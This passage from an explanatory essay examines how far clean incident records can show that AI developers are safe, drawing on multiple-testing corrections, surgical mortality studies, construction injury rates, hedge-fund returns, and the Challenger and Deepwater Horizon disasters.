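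The test is also better at identifying a bad developer than a good one. With six incidents and eight developers, every simulation leaves at least two developers with clean records, so the test can't distinguish a clean record from luck. But if one developer had four or more of the six incidents, luck would be a doubtful explanation, because that happens to some developer only 2.4% of the time when all are equally safe.

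Wrong exposure figures can easily produce a false alarm. Suppose all eight developers have the same incident rate, but one has half the industry's exposure and the other seven share the rest equally. Six or more clean records will then occur 15% of the time, because the largest developer tends to have most of the incidents. An analyst who assumed equal exposure would put the chance at 0.7%.

### When one flaw causes several incidents

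The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but AI developers share vulnerabilities, just as many funds own the same stocks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists several that worry insurers, including attacks that corrupt many developers' training data, jailbreaks that work on every model, and flaws in protocols that nearly all AI agents use. Researchers have already found a vulnerability that affected every agent built on one Salesforce product.

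Such a flaw can make equally careful developers look different. Suppose, in the invented industry, that four of the eight developers use the same software tool and that a flaw in it causes all six incidents. The other four developers will certainly have clean records, and the chance of six or more clean records rises from 0.7% to 9%. If nobody had reason to suspect the flaw, the four developers that used something else were just lucky, although choosing a reliable tool is arguably part of good practice.

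The effect is larger when a single event causes several incidents at the same company. If the six incidents came from two attacks, each causing three incidents at one developer, at least six of the eight developers would have clean records. The test would then reject luck every time, even if all eight were equally safe. An analyst can avoid this by counting the two attacks instead of the six incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues follow a similar rule, treating a harmful episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. With only two events, however, the test could never reject luck, because even the most extreme result, both events at the same developer, would happen by chance one time in eight.

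A flaw that affects all the developers has the opposite effect. If it causes one incident at each of the eight, none has a clean record, and the test shows no sign of a difference even if some developers are far better than others at preventing ordinary incidents.

The simulation can allow for shared shocks by assigning whole events rather than single incidents. When it draws a flaw in a common tool, every developer that uses the tool could have an incident. This requires a map of which developers depend on which software, cloud companies and data. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, want insurers to build such maps for AI agents and say that nobody is systematically tracking the necessary figures. They also caution against exaggerating the problem, because companies replace much of their AI software every few months, which limits how long a flaw survives,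 and attacks that could disrupt all AI agents at once have so far only been demonstrated.

### Hospitals where nobody died

Surgery has far more data than AI, and surgical researchers have studied both how many cases a fair comparison needs and what happens after a clean record. In *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) studied seven operations for which a US government agency had proposed death rates as a quality measure. For each operation, they calculated how many cases a hospital would need before a test could reliably detect a death rate twice the national average, and compared that with the number hospitals performed in three years.

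The minimum was 64 cases for brain surgery, which had a death rate of 10.7%, and 2,668 for hip replacement, which had a death rate of 0.3%. The minimum for heart bypass surgery was 219, and 90% of the hospitals that performed it reached that number. Most hospitals fell short for each of the other six operations, and fewer than 1% had enough cases for hip replacement.

The minimum caseloads for brain surgery and hip replacement are very different, but an average hospital would expect about seven or eight deaths at either minimum. By the same arithmetic, to tell whether an AI developer is twice as dangerous as average, we would need enough exposure for an average developer to expect about seven or eight serious incidents. In the invented industry above, each developer expects 0.75.

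Dimick and Welch then tested clean records directly in *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*. They used national records from Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers older people, for five operations with death rates above 4%. For each operation, they identified hospitals with no deaths from 1997 to 1999 and compared their death rates in 2000 with those of all other hospitals. The relative risks in the table adjust for differences between patients. A figure below 1 means the hospitals with clean records did better.

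| Operation | Death rate in 2000, hospitals with no earlier deaths | Death rate in 2000, other hospitals | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 11.2% | 8.7% | 1.29 (1.04 to 1.59) |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.29) |
| Lung cancer | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.15) |
| Colon cancer | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Heart bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.04) |

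Patients who chose a hospital because nobody had died there gained no clear advantage for any of the five operations, and for pancreatic cancer their risk was higher. The main reason is probably that the hospitals without deaths had fewer cases of all five operations, as MDedge reports, and so fewer chances for a death. For colon cancer, they had only a quarter as many cases as other hospitals, according to Respectful Insolence's *Surgery* (2008), a commentary by the surgeon David Gorski. A hospital with an average death rate for pancreatic surgery that did five such operations in three years (an invented caseload) would have a 63% chance of no deaths.

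If luck alone explained the clean records, those hospitals would have had average results the following year. Their worse-than-average results for pancreatic surgery suggest that selecting for clean records also selected for something harmful. Gorski notes that for some complex operations, hospitals that perform more of them tend to have better results. Choosing hospitals with no deaths means choosing mostly small ones, which may have less practice. Something similar could happen with AI if small developers have cleaner records because few people use their models, but also have fewer staff working on safety.

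The study does not show that clean records are worthless. For heart bypass, hospitals without deaths had a 19% lower risk, and the interval extends to 39% lower. That difference could be due to chance, but bypass was also the one operation that most hospitals performed often enough for a fair comparison, so we would expect a clean record to be more informative for bypass than for the other operations.

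Small hospitals are more likely than large ones to appear at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance, because their results vary more. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found a pattern consistent with this when they reanalysed death rates for 152 English hospital trusts, after a newspaper had named the best and the worst. Numbers are also small in American cancer surgery. *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults* found that for nine types of cancer, a quarter of hospitals had performed fewer than three operations in three years. If each operation carried a 5% risk of death (an invented figure), a hospital that performed two would have about a 90% chance of recording no deaths.

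### Injury rates on building sites

Construction companies in the United States often choose contractors by their total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time workers do in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) examines how well the rate measures a company's safety.

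They give the hypothetical example of a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. A client might well prefer the second company. To apply the incident test, we keep the total of 31 injuries fixed and assign them at random in proportion to hours worked. The smaller company would average 4.4 injuries and would have seven or more 13% of the time, so luck could easily account for its 75% higher rate.

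Hallowell and colleagues also collected monthly figures from ten construction companies over 15 years. They fitted a statistical model to each company's history, used repeated sampling to test how well the model predicted injury rates that were not used to fit it, and ran simulations to estimate the role of chance. They concluded that the injury rate is "96% to 98% random" and that predicting future rates reasonably well takes at least 100 months of data. The paper reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right because it would require about 109 million full-time employees across the ten companies. A total of 3.26 billion seems more likely.

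Hallowell and colleagues base the 96% to 98% figure on their best model, which predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. This does not mean that luck explains 96% to 98% of the differences between companies, because even a perfect model can fail that kind of test. If we knew for certain that a company should expect 100 injuries, it would still have exactly 100 only 4% of the time, though it would nearly always have between 80 and 120. How bad a 4% success rate is therefore depends on how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. The models also followed each company over time, so the result mainly shows that a good or bad month means little. It does not show how much the ten companies differed in their long-run rates, which is what a client choosing a contractor wants to know.

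The need for 100 months of data is a bigger problem when judging AI developers by their records, because serious AI incidents are far rarer than recordable injuries. A company with 100 full-time workers and an average rate of one injury per 200,000 hours has a 37% chance of a year without injuries, and a large contractor may have dozens a year.

Counting milder incidents may not make up for the shortage of severe ones. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between companies' recordable injury rates and deaths. They infer that minor injuries and deaths occur for different reasons, so reducing one need not reduce the other. However, deaths are so rare that a weak association would be hard to detect, even with 15 years of data from ten companies.

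## Correcting for many developers and many kinds of incident

The simulation with eight developers tests whether luck can explain a whole industry's records. Customers and regulators usually want to judge one company, and it tends to be the one with the best record. An ordinary test doesn't account for that selection, so it makes luck look like skill, as it would for the best performer among many funds run without skill.

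Suppose eight developers are all average, and each should expect three serious incidents over some period (invented figures). A clean record at a developer named in advance would just pass the usual 5% test, as Alder's does. But if each of $n$ independent tests has a chance $c$ of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-c)^n$, as Hemerik explains in *Multiple Testing* (2026). The chance of at least one clean record is therefore 34% with eight developers, and would be 64% with 20. Looking only at the developer with the best record also exaggerates its skill. The best of the eight records would contain 0.85 incidents on average, so that developer would seem to have prevented about two incidents, even though all eight are equally safe.

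### Three corrections on one set of p-values

Statisticians have several ways to correct for this, which can give different results on the same data. In an invented example, an analyst counts minor incidents, which are common enough to test, at eight developers, A to H, and compares each count with a known industry average. The null hypothesis for each developer is that its true rate equals the average, and the p-value accounts for deviations in either direction. The four smallest p-values all belong to developers with fewer incidents than expected.

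| Developer | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Storey's estimated share of false discoveries if the list stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 1.6% |
| B | 0.015 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 3.0% |
| C | 0.018 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 | 2.4% |
| D | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 4.1% |
| E | 0.13 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 | 10% |
| F | 0.34 | 0.00625 | 0.0375 | 23% |
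| G | 0.62 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 | 35% |
| H | 0.88 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 44% |

Without any correction, a 5% test would declare A, B, C and D safer than average.

The *Bonferroni correction* limits the chance of getting any false positives. The analyst chooses an acceptable chance, here 5%, divides it by the number of tests to get 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and accepts only p-values at or below that, which leaves only A. The method works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and eight chances of 0.625% add up to 5%. This is true however the tests depend on one another, which is useful when developers share vulnerabilities. However, the correction is often stricter than necessary, especially if the p-values tend to rise and fall together.

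Benjamini and Hochberg thought that this was too strict for many purposes. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* instead. This is the expected share of false positives among all the positives, counting the share as zero if there are none. For developers, it is the expected share of lucky ones among those that the test declares skilled. Their procedure has four steps:

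1. Sort the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a limit $q$ for the false discovery rate, such as 5%, and give the $i$-th smallest p-value a cut-off of $iq/n$.
3. Start with the largest p-value and work down until one is at or below its cut-off.
4. Accept that one and every smaller one.

Working down from H, the first developer to pass is C, whose p-value of 0.018 is below its cut-off of 0.01875. We therefore classify A, B and C as safer. B's p-value is above its own cut-off, but B is included because C passed. To see why this is reasonable, suppose all eight developers were average. We would then expect 8 × 0.018, or 0.144, of them to have p-values of 0.018 or less by chance. Three do, so chance accounts for at most about 4.8% of the list.

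The choice of correction method can change a conclusion about deaths. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients on 15 kinds of cardiac and other events. The investigators had reported lower hospital mortality with one treatment, based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.0095. With the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033, only three results remained significant, for allergic reactions and bleeding. With Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, the mortality result was also significant, because its p-value was the fourth smallest and the cut-off for that rank was 0.0133.

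Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure works when the tests are independent, and Hemerik notes that it also works under a certain kind of positive dependence. The tests of developers may meet neither condition. If the analyst compares each developer with the group's total, an extra incident at one makes the others look better, so the tests are negatively dependent. A stricter variant works under any dependence, but it would declare none of these eight developers safer.

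The procedure also treats every developer as possibly average, even when the p-values suggest that many are not. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, uses the large p-values to estimate the share of true nulls, meaning the developers that really are average. If a developer is average, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it is much better or worse than average, its p-value should be close to 0. So nearly all the large p-values should belong to average developers:

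1. Choose a point above which nearly all p-values should come from true nulls, such as 0.5.
2. Count the p-values above it. Here there are two, G and H.
3. Scale up to the whole range. If half the range contains two average developers, the whole range should contain about four, so the estimated share of true nulls is 4/8, or 50%.
4. For any proposed cut-off, multiply the estimated number of average developers by the cut-off, and divide by the number of developers at or below it.

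With a cut-off of 0.041, we expect 4 × 0.041 = 0.164 false positives among four developers, or 4.1% of the four. Storey's method therefore adds D to the list, which now has the same four developers as the uncorrected test.

However, an estimate based on two p-values is fragile. If G's p-value had been 0.49 instead of 0.62, the estimated share of average developers would have halved to 25%. Storey also argues for measuring the share of false discoveries only in cases where the test picks out at least one developer, since otherwise there are no discoveries to be false. This adjustment makes no difference with thousands of tests, but with these eight it raises the estimate for the list of four from 4.1% to a deliberately pessimistic 14%.

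### How many fund managers have skill

There are enough mutual funds to supply the p-values that Storey's method needs. The bootstrap studies tested whether luck could explain the best funds' returns, but Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, wanted to know what share of all managers had skill. They estimated alphas for 2,076 US stock funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006, and calculated a p-value for each, with the null hypothesis that the fund's true alpha was zero after costs.

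They illustrate the method with simulated funds, 75% of which have zero alpha. When they sort the p-values into ten equal intervals, each of the four intervals above 0.6 contains about 7.5% of the funds. Those four intervals hold 30% of the funds in 40% of the range, and dividing 30% by 0.4 gives the true 75%.

For the real funds, Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled (a negative alpha after costs) and 0.6% were skilled. The last figure has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so they couldn't rule out that none were skilled. At a 20% significance level, 170 funds, or 8.2%, had significantly positive alphas, but luck among the zero-alpha funds accounted for nearly all of them.

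A bad record was much more informative than a good one. At the 5% level, 11.7% of funds had significantly negative alphas, and bad luck explained only 1.9 percentage points of that, so about five in six of these funds really were unskilled. Only 2.2% had significantly positive alphas, and good luck explained 1.9 points of that, so most of these funds were lucky rather than skilled. The same test at the same level was more reliable for negative alphas because there were many unskilled funds and hardly any skilled ones.

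These shares depend on the definition of skill and on the period. Before deducting fees and expenses, 9.6% of funds had positive alphas. In the data up to the end of 1989, 14.4% were skilled even after costs. Barras and colleagues also used the correction to choose funds each year from 1980, with a cut-off that became stricter when luck was more common. The chosen funds went on to earn an alpha of 1.45% a year.

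The method assumes that funds with real skill, or a real lack of it, have small p-values. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) argue that fund returns are too noisy for this assumption to hold. In their rough calculation, a typical fund's returns have a standard deviation of 5% a month, and market factors explain 80% of the variance. Over 384 months, the full length of the data, the fund's estimated alpha has a standard error of about 0.115% a month. A fund with a true alpha of 2% a year therefore has a 20% chance of a p-value above 0.5. Because the method doubles the count above 0.5 to cover the whole range, it treats about 40% of such funds as having zero alpha.

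Most funds have much shorter records. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that with record lengths like those of real funds, which average about 180 months, the method misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% and 90% of those with alphas of plus or minus 1%. In one simulated population, 6% of funds had zero alpha and the rest had alphas of plus or minus 1%, but the method estimated the zero-alpha share at 80%, even with 384 months of data for every fund.

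Including more funds did not reduce the error, just as weighing more people on a biased scale does not make their average weight more accurate. Longer records helped, but so slowly that 200 years of returns would not have been enough in one simulation.

They also point out an inconsistency in the original results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so a fund with zero alpha after expenses must have a positive alpha before them. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alphas before them, but the method found only about 10%. This is hard to explain unless the method misses many alphas of around 1%.

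Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied to the critics in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020). They reproduced the critics' results, then showed that reasonable changes to the simulation's settings reduced the bias considerably. With data up to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with a 2% alpha fell from 65% to 32%. They still advise anyone using the method in finance to check it against the kind of data involved, especially when the sample is small. The two sides now disagree about the size of the error rather than its cause, and even the lower rate means missing nearly a third of funds with alphas that investors would care about.

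Using other data alongside returns can increase a test's power to detect skill. In simulations, *Mutual Funds' Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* found more of the truly skilled funds when it added an informative fund characteristic to the false discovery method.

### The smallest p-value a clean record can reach

A developer with a clean record has a simpler problem than a fund manager, because its record cannot get any better. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the developer's incident rate is at least λ, and it has had no incidents in $T$ units of exposure. This null hypothesis covers many possible rates, and the p-value has to be the largest probability that any of them gives. The lowest rate, λ itself, makes a clean record most likely, so the p-value is

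$$p=e^{-\lambda T}.$$

An incident-free record gives the smallest p-value a developer can get. If the developer's exposure is too small for that p-value to reach the cut-off, it cannot pass the test, even if its models could never cause an incident.

For a single developer at the 5% level, $\lambda T$ has to be at least $\ln 20$, or 3.0 expected incidents, which is the rule of three again. For one of eight developers with a Bonferroni correction, the p-value must be at most 0.00625, so

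$$\lambda T\ge\ln\frac{8}{0.05}=\ln 160\approx 5.1.$$

Each developer therefore needs enough exposure that a developer with incident rate λ would expect about 5.1 incidents. At an invented rate of 0.1 a year, that takes 51 incident-free years, compared with 30 for a single developer. The requirement rises slowly with more developers, to 6.0 expected incidents for 20 developers and 7.6 for 100. So most of the difficulty comes from having little exposure, and the correction makes it somewhat worse.

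The correction also makes careful developers easier to miss. Alder, which was twice as safe as average, had a 22% chance of passing the single test. With just enough exposure for a clean record to pass the Bonferroni test, its chance would be 8%, because it would have to go longer without an incident. A developer ten times as safe as average would still have a 60% chance of passing.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when several developers have clean records, but it makes each developer's result depend on the others' records. Suppose all eight developers have enough exposure to expect 3.5 incidents at rate λ, so a clean record has a p-value of 0.030. If five have clean records, the cut-off for the fifth is 0.031 and all five pass. If one of them then has an incident, the cut-off for the remaining four is 0.025 and they all fail, though their own records haven't changed. This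 seems unfair to the four, but it is partly justified because low incident rates are probably common when many developers have clean records, which makes any one clean record more likely to result from a low rate.

Storey's method doesn't work here. Barras and colleagues note that it cannot handle one-sided null hypotheses such as "the rate is at least λ", because developers with rates above λ tend to have p-values closer to 1, so the p-values of the true nulls are not evenly spread. The method also fails when exposure is low. If the expected number of incidents is 0.6 for each developer, even a clean record has a p-value of 0.55, so every p-value is above 0.5 and the method estimates that 200% of the developers are true nulls.

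### Developers too small to test

Dividing the 5% equally among all developers wastes part of it on companies that could never pass. A test that can't reject its null hypothesis can't produce a false positive, so the correction need not allow for it. In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone published a modified Bonferroni method that avoids this waste. Doehler, Durand and Roquain (2017) trace the idea to Tukey and Mantel in 1980.

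Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, set out the procedure, which suits counts of side effects in clinical trials as well as counts of incidents. For clean records, it goes as follows:

1. Work out the smallest p-value that each developer could reach, which is $e^{-\lambda T}$ for its own exposure.
2. For $k=1$, count the developers whose smallest p-value is at or below $0.05/k$.
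3. If the count is more than $k$, increase $k$ by one and count again. Stop when the count is $k$ or less.
4. Use $0.05/k$ as the cut-off for everybody.

Suppose the expected numbers of incidents for eight developers at rate λ are 6, 4.5, 4.2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 (invented figures). The lowest possible p-values, which come from clean records, are 0.0025, 0.011 and 0.015 for the three largest developers and 0.22 for the fourth. Three developers could get below 0.05 at $k=1$ and three could get below 0.025 at $k=2$, so the procedure continues. At $k=3$, the same three could get below 0.0167, and because their number no longer exceeds $k$, the procedure stops. A developer with a clean record now needs 4.1 expected incidents to pass, instead of the 5.1 needed under the ordinary Bonferroni cut-off. If the three largest developers all have clean records, all three pass, whereas only the first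 would pass under Bonferroni.

*Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) observes that an analyst can do the screening before anyone collects the incident data, because it depends only on exposure. Dropping a developer after seeing that it had an incident would be cheating. Dropping the five small companies does not imply that they are safe or unsafe.

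Under Tarone's method, relaxing the significance level can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose two developers have expected incident counts of 3.2 and 2.9, so their smallest possible p-values are 0.041 and 0.055. At the 5% level only the first is testable, and it passes with a clean record. If the analyst relaxes the level to 6%, the second becomes testable, the cut-off falls to 0.03, and the first developer fails with the same record. Later statisticians corrected this flaw. Zhu and Guo's method also avoids it, and uses all the p-values that each test could produce instead of just the smallest. In the example with eight developers, their method raises the cut-off slightly to 0.01735, which is enough for the largest developer to pass even with one incident.

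These corrections don't help if every developer has little exposure. In the invented industry described earlier, where each of the eight developers had an expected 0.75 incidents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.47, so Tarone's method would leave no developers to test.

### One kind of harm at a time

A company might report that it has had no serious incidents involving biological weapons, or none involving fraud. Separate records are useful because good practice against one kind of harm may do little against another, but they also give a company more chances to have a clean record by luck. For example, suppose an average developer should expect three serious incidents, divided equally among five kinds of harm (invented figures). It has only a 5% chance of a clean record overall. But it expects 0.6 incidents of each kind, so it has a 55% chance of a clean record for any given kind and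 a 98% chance of having no incidents of at least one kind. Nearly every average developer could therefore advertise a clean record for some kind of harm. Choosing the starting date after the fact has a similar effect, since any company can start counting just after its last incident.

Correcting for this requires much more exposure. Eight developers and five kinds of harm make 40 tests, so a Bonferroni correction requires $\ln(40/0.05)$, or 6.7, expected incidents for each kind of harm at each developer. To pass all five tests, a developer would need enough exposure to expect 33 incidents in total, compared with 5.1 if each developer's whole record were tested once. An analyst can reduce the exposure needed by choosing in advance to test only the one or two kinds of harm that matter most.

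Which correction to use depends on the decision that follows. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the chance of any error when a single error would spoil the conclusion, for example when choosing one new treatment from several that have beaten a standard one. A government picking one developer for a sensitive contract faces much the same choice. They prefer controlling the false discovery rate when many results feed into one overall judgement that a few mistakes wouldn't change, or when the results are leads for further study. That could suit a regulator forming a general view of a company from its record on many minor harms. It suits severe harms less well, because the false discovery rate counts all errors equally, so correct findings about fraud, spam and privacy can offset wrongly declaring a company safe against biological weapons.

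### Praising the lucky or missing the careful

Fewer lucky developers get credit for safety skill under a stricter cut-off, but so do fewer careful ones. Hemerik points out that a missed discovery is in a sense not an error, because someone who fails to reject a null hypothesis has made no claim. But a careful company that gets no credit may lose customers to a cheaper, less careful rival. Harvey and Liu (2020) weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other for mutual funds.

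Suppose four of eight developers are average and expect three incidents each, while the other four are ten times safer and expect 0.3 (invented figures). A regulator who praises every clean record will, on average, praise 2.96 of the safer developers and 0.20 average ones who were lucky. A regulator who applies the Bonferroni correction will praise nobody, because a clean record is too weak as evidence when an average developer would expect only three incidents. The stricter regulator avoids 0.20 false endorsements but misses 2.96 safer developers, which is worthwhile only if a false endorsement is at least 15 times as harmful as a miss.

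A ratio of 15 seems far too high if praise only leads researchers to study the company's methods, since a false endorsement would then waste some of their time, but it may be too low if praise lets the company skip outside testing of a dangerous model. The figure also depends on how many developers are careful. If only one of the eight were careful, the regulator who praises every clean record would praise 0.74 careful developers and 0.35 lucky ones on average, and strictness would be worthwhile if a false endorsement were just over twice as harmful as a miss.

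## Clean records produced by rare, large risks

Corrections for multiple testing guard against luck, but they don't help when almost all of a developer's risk comes from one rare event. Such a developer can easily have a better record than a safer rival.

Suppose a developer called Birch averages 0.3 serious incidents a year, each doing one unit of harm (invented figures). Its rival Cedar replaces the separate safeguards on its products with one shared system. This ends ordinary failures, but the shared system has a 2% chance each year of failing everywhere at once and doing 1,000 units of harm. Birch has a 30% chance of four clean years, and Cedar has a 92% chance. Cedar is therefore about three times as likely to have a clean four-year record, even though its expected harm is 20 units a year, compared with 0.3 for Birch.

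### A fund that sold insurance against crashes

Financial economists know this problem well. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, and uses real market prices to calculate how it would have performed from January 1992 to December 1999. The table compares the fund with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

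| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 invested at the start | $27 | $3.67 |

The strategy behind this record, which most managers would envy, takes no skill at picking investments. Each month the fund sold put options on the index. The seller of a put receives a payment immediately and must compensate the buyer if the index is below an agreed level when the option expires. The fund chose levels about 7% below the current index and options lasting up to three months, so it was selling insurance against a sharp fall.

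In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 contracts with an agreed level of 360. It received about $1.06 million, the most it could gain from them. If the index had been 20% lower when the contracts expired, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, and its net loss would have exceeded its starting capital of $10 million. Instead the index rose to 419 by mid-January, and the fund gained 8.1% in its first month.

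The eight years contained no crash on that scale. The closest was in August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. It gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken this as proof that the fund could survive a crisis.

The bootstrap wouldn't have exposed the fund either, because resampling a record without a crash produces only simulated histories without one. Estimates of rare events improve only slowly as records get longer. Lo calculates that estimating a 5% yearly probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

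Seeing what a fund owns may not reveal its risk. Lo's second invented fund trades the shares of 500 companies, buying more of a share when its price falls and selling when it rises. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of somebody who has sold a put on each company's shares, with an agreed price far below the current one, but the weekly positions in any one company look like ordinary bargain-hunting. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a complete list of its safeguards, and outsiders might still not notice that they all depend on one piece of software.

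Selling this kind of insurance becomes a problem when investors mistake the payments for evidence of skill. Lo does not object to the selling itself. Companies that insure other insurers against hurricanes and earthquakes do it openly, estimate the probabilities and hold reserves for the losses.

### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

Two papers by Dean Foster and Peyton Young show how general the problem is. *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008) shows that under any fee scheme that does not penalise managers for poor performance, unskilled managers can earn at least as much in fees, per dollar of expected returns, as the most skilled. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) proves that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their past returns. Postponing bonuses, or making managers repay them after a loss, does not solve the problem.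 Foster and Young find that even with outright penalties, unskilled managers can capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled ones.

Suppose a skilled manager reliably earns 11% a year more than the safe rate (an invented figure). An unskilled manager can match this by taking a bet each year with a 90% chance of gaining 11% and a 10% chance of losing everything. Investors gain nothing on average from this bet, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. But until the loss comes, the two managers have identical returns, so no analysis of those returns can tell them apart.

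The unskilled manager has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of getting through five years without the loss. Five good years therefore favour "skilled" over "imitator" by only 1.7 to one, and ten good years by 2.9 to one. In an ordinary statistical test, the same record would look like overwhelming evidence of skill, because such a test estimates the role of luck from the variation in returns, and a steady 11% has almost none.

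The result holds only if investors judge by returns alone and managers can buy or construct such bets at a fair price. Foster and Young say that transparency about managers' positions and strategies can prevent the gaming, though Lo's second fund suggests that investors would also need the expertise to interpret what they see. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* describes strategies with "very rare and large losses" as especially well suited to disguising luck as skill, and such a strategy can produce a misleading record even if the manager sincerely believes in it.

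For an AI developer, leaving out an expensive safeguard can have much the same effect as a financial bet of this kind. Every year, the company saves money and releases its models sooner, while the disaster the safeguard would have prevented may not come for a long time. If it does come, much of the loss will fall on other people.

### Eight firms and the ones that disappear

Now suppose that eight firms each run a 10% chance of disaster every year (an invented figure). One of them has a 35% chance of ten clean years. If the disasters are independent, the chance that at least one firm has a clean decade is

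$$1-(1-0.9^{10})^8\approx 97\%.$$

On average, 2.8 of the eight firms will go ten years without an incident. At least one almost certainly will, even though all eight are equally dangerous.

If a disaster at any of the eight firms would come from a flaw they all share, all eight will have a clean decade 35% of the time, and otherwise none will. Their ordinary results may not show whether they share such a flaw. In Lo's model of hedge funds, a rare shock hits every fund at once. If the shock has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in each period and ten times the variance of a fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between two funds is below 1% overall but about 91% when the shock occurs.

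Firms that have a disaster may also drop out of the data, creating *survivorship bias*. Lo notes that few hedge fund databases keep the histories of closed funds, partly because their main users want managers they can still invest with. Suppose 100 firms start with the same 10% yearly risk, and any firm that has a disaster closes. After ten years about 35 remain, with roughly 350 firm-years between them and no disasters. Applying the rule of three to the survivors would give an upper bound of 0.9% a year, less than a tenth of the true risk. Including the closed firms gives about 65 disasters in 651 firm-years, which is the correct 10%.

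Frontier AI developers are few and well known, so an analyst can avoid this mistake by listing them at the start of the period and following every one, including any that later close or merge. It would be harder to do the same for the thousands of small companies that build products on their models.

### Successful flights as proof of safety

Engineers can also think a system with a hidden risk is safe, even when they have seen signs of the risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every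 day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 earlier flights did little to settle the disagreement. The chance that all 24 would succeed was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so the successes favoured the managers by only 1.3 to one. With the 25th flight included, the record favours the engineers by nearly 800 to one. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost two flights, or about one in 68.

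NASA had better evidence of the shuttle's risk than its count of successful flights, because on several flights hot gas had eroded or leaked past the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Officials accepted the risk partly because the shuttle had already flown with it and returned. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three".

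Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. If a crack appears in a bridge beam under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through. The rings were not meant to erode at all, and because nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

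Feynman also describes how changing the definition of failure can make a safety record look better. Turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines tended to crack. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure, and NASA had apparently intended to follow its rule that engine parts must run without failure for twice their permitted time. But NASA then set the limit for one set of blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time after which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer than that had cracks. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepts that this might have been safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubts that anyone knew this.

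### Zero injuries on the Deepwater Horizon

A record can also be clean for one kind of harm while the danger lies in another. In April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of a well. The resulting explosion killed 11 people and led to an enormous oil spill. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, company executives had flown to the rig partly to commend its workers for having no injuries that kept anyone off work.

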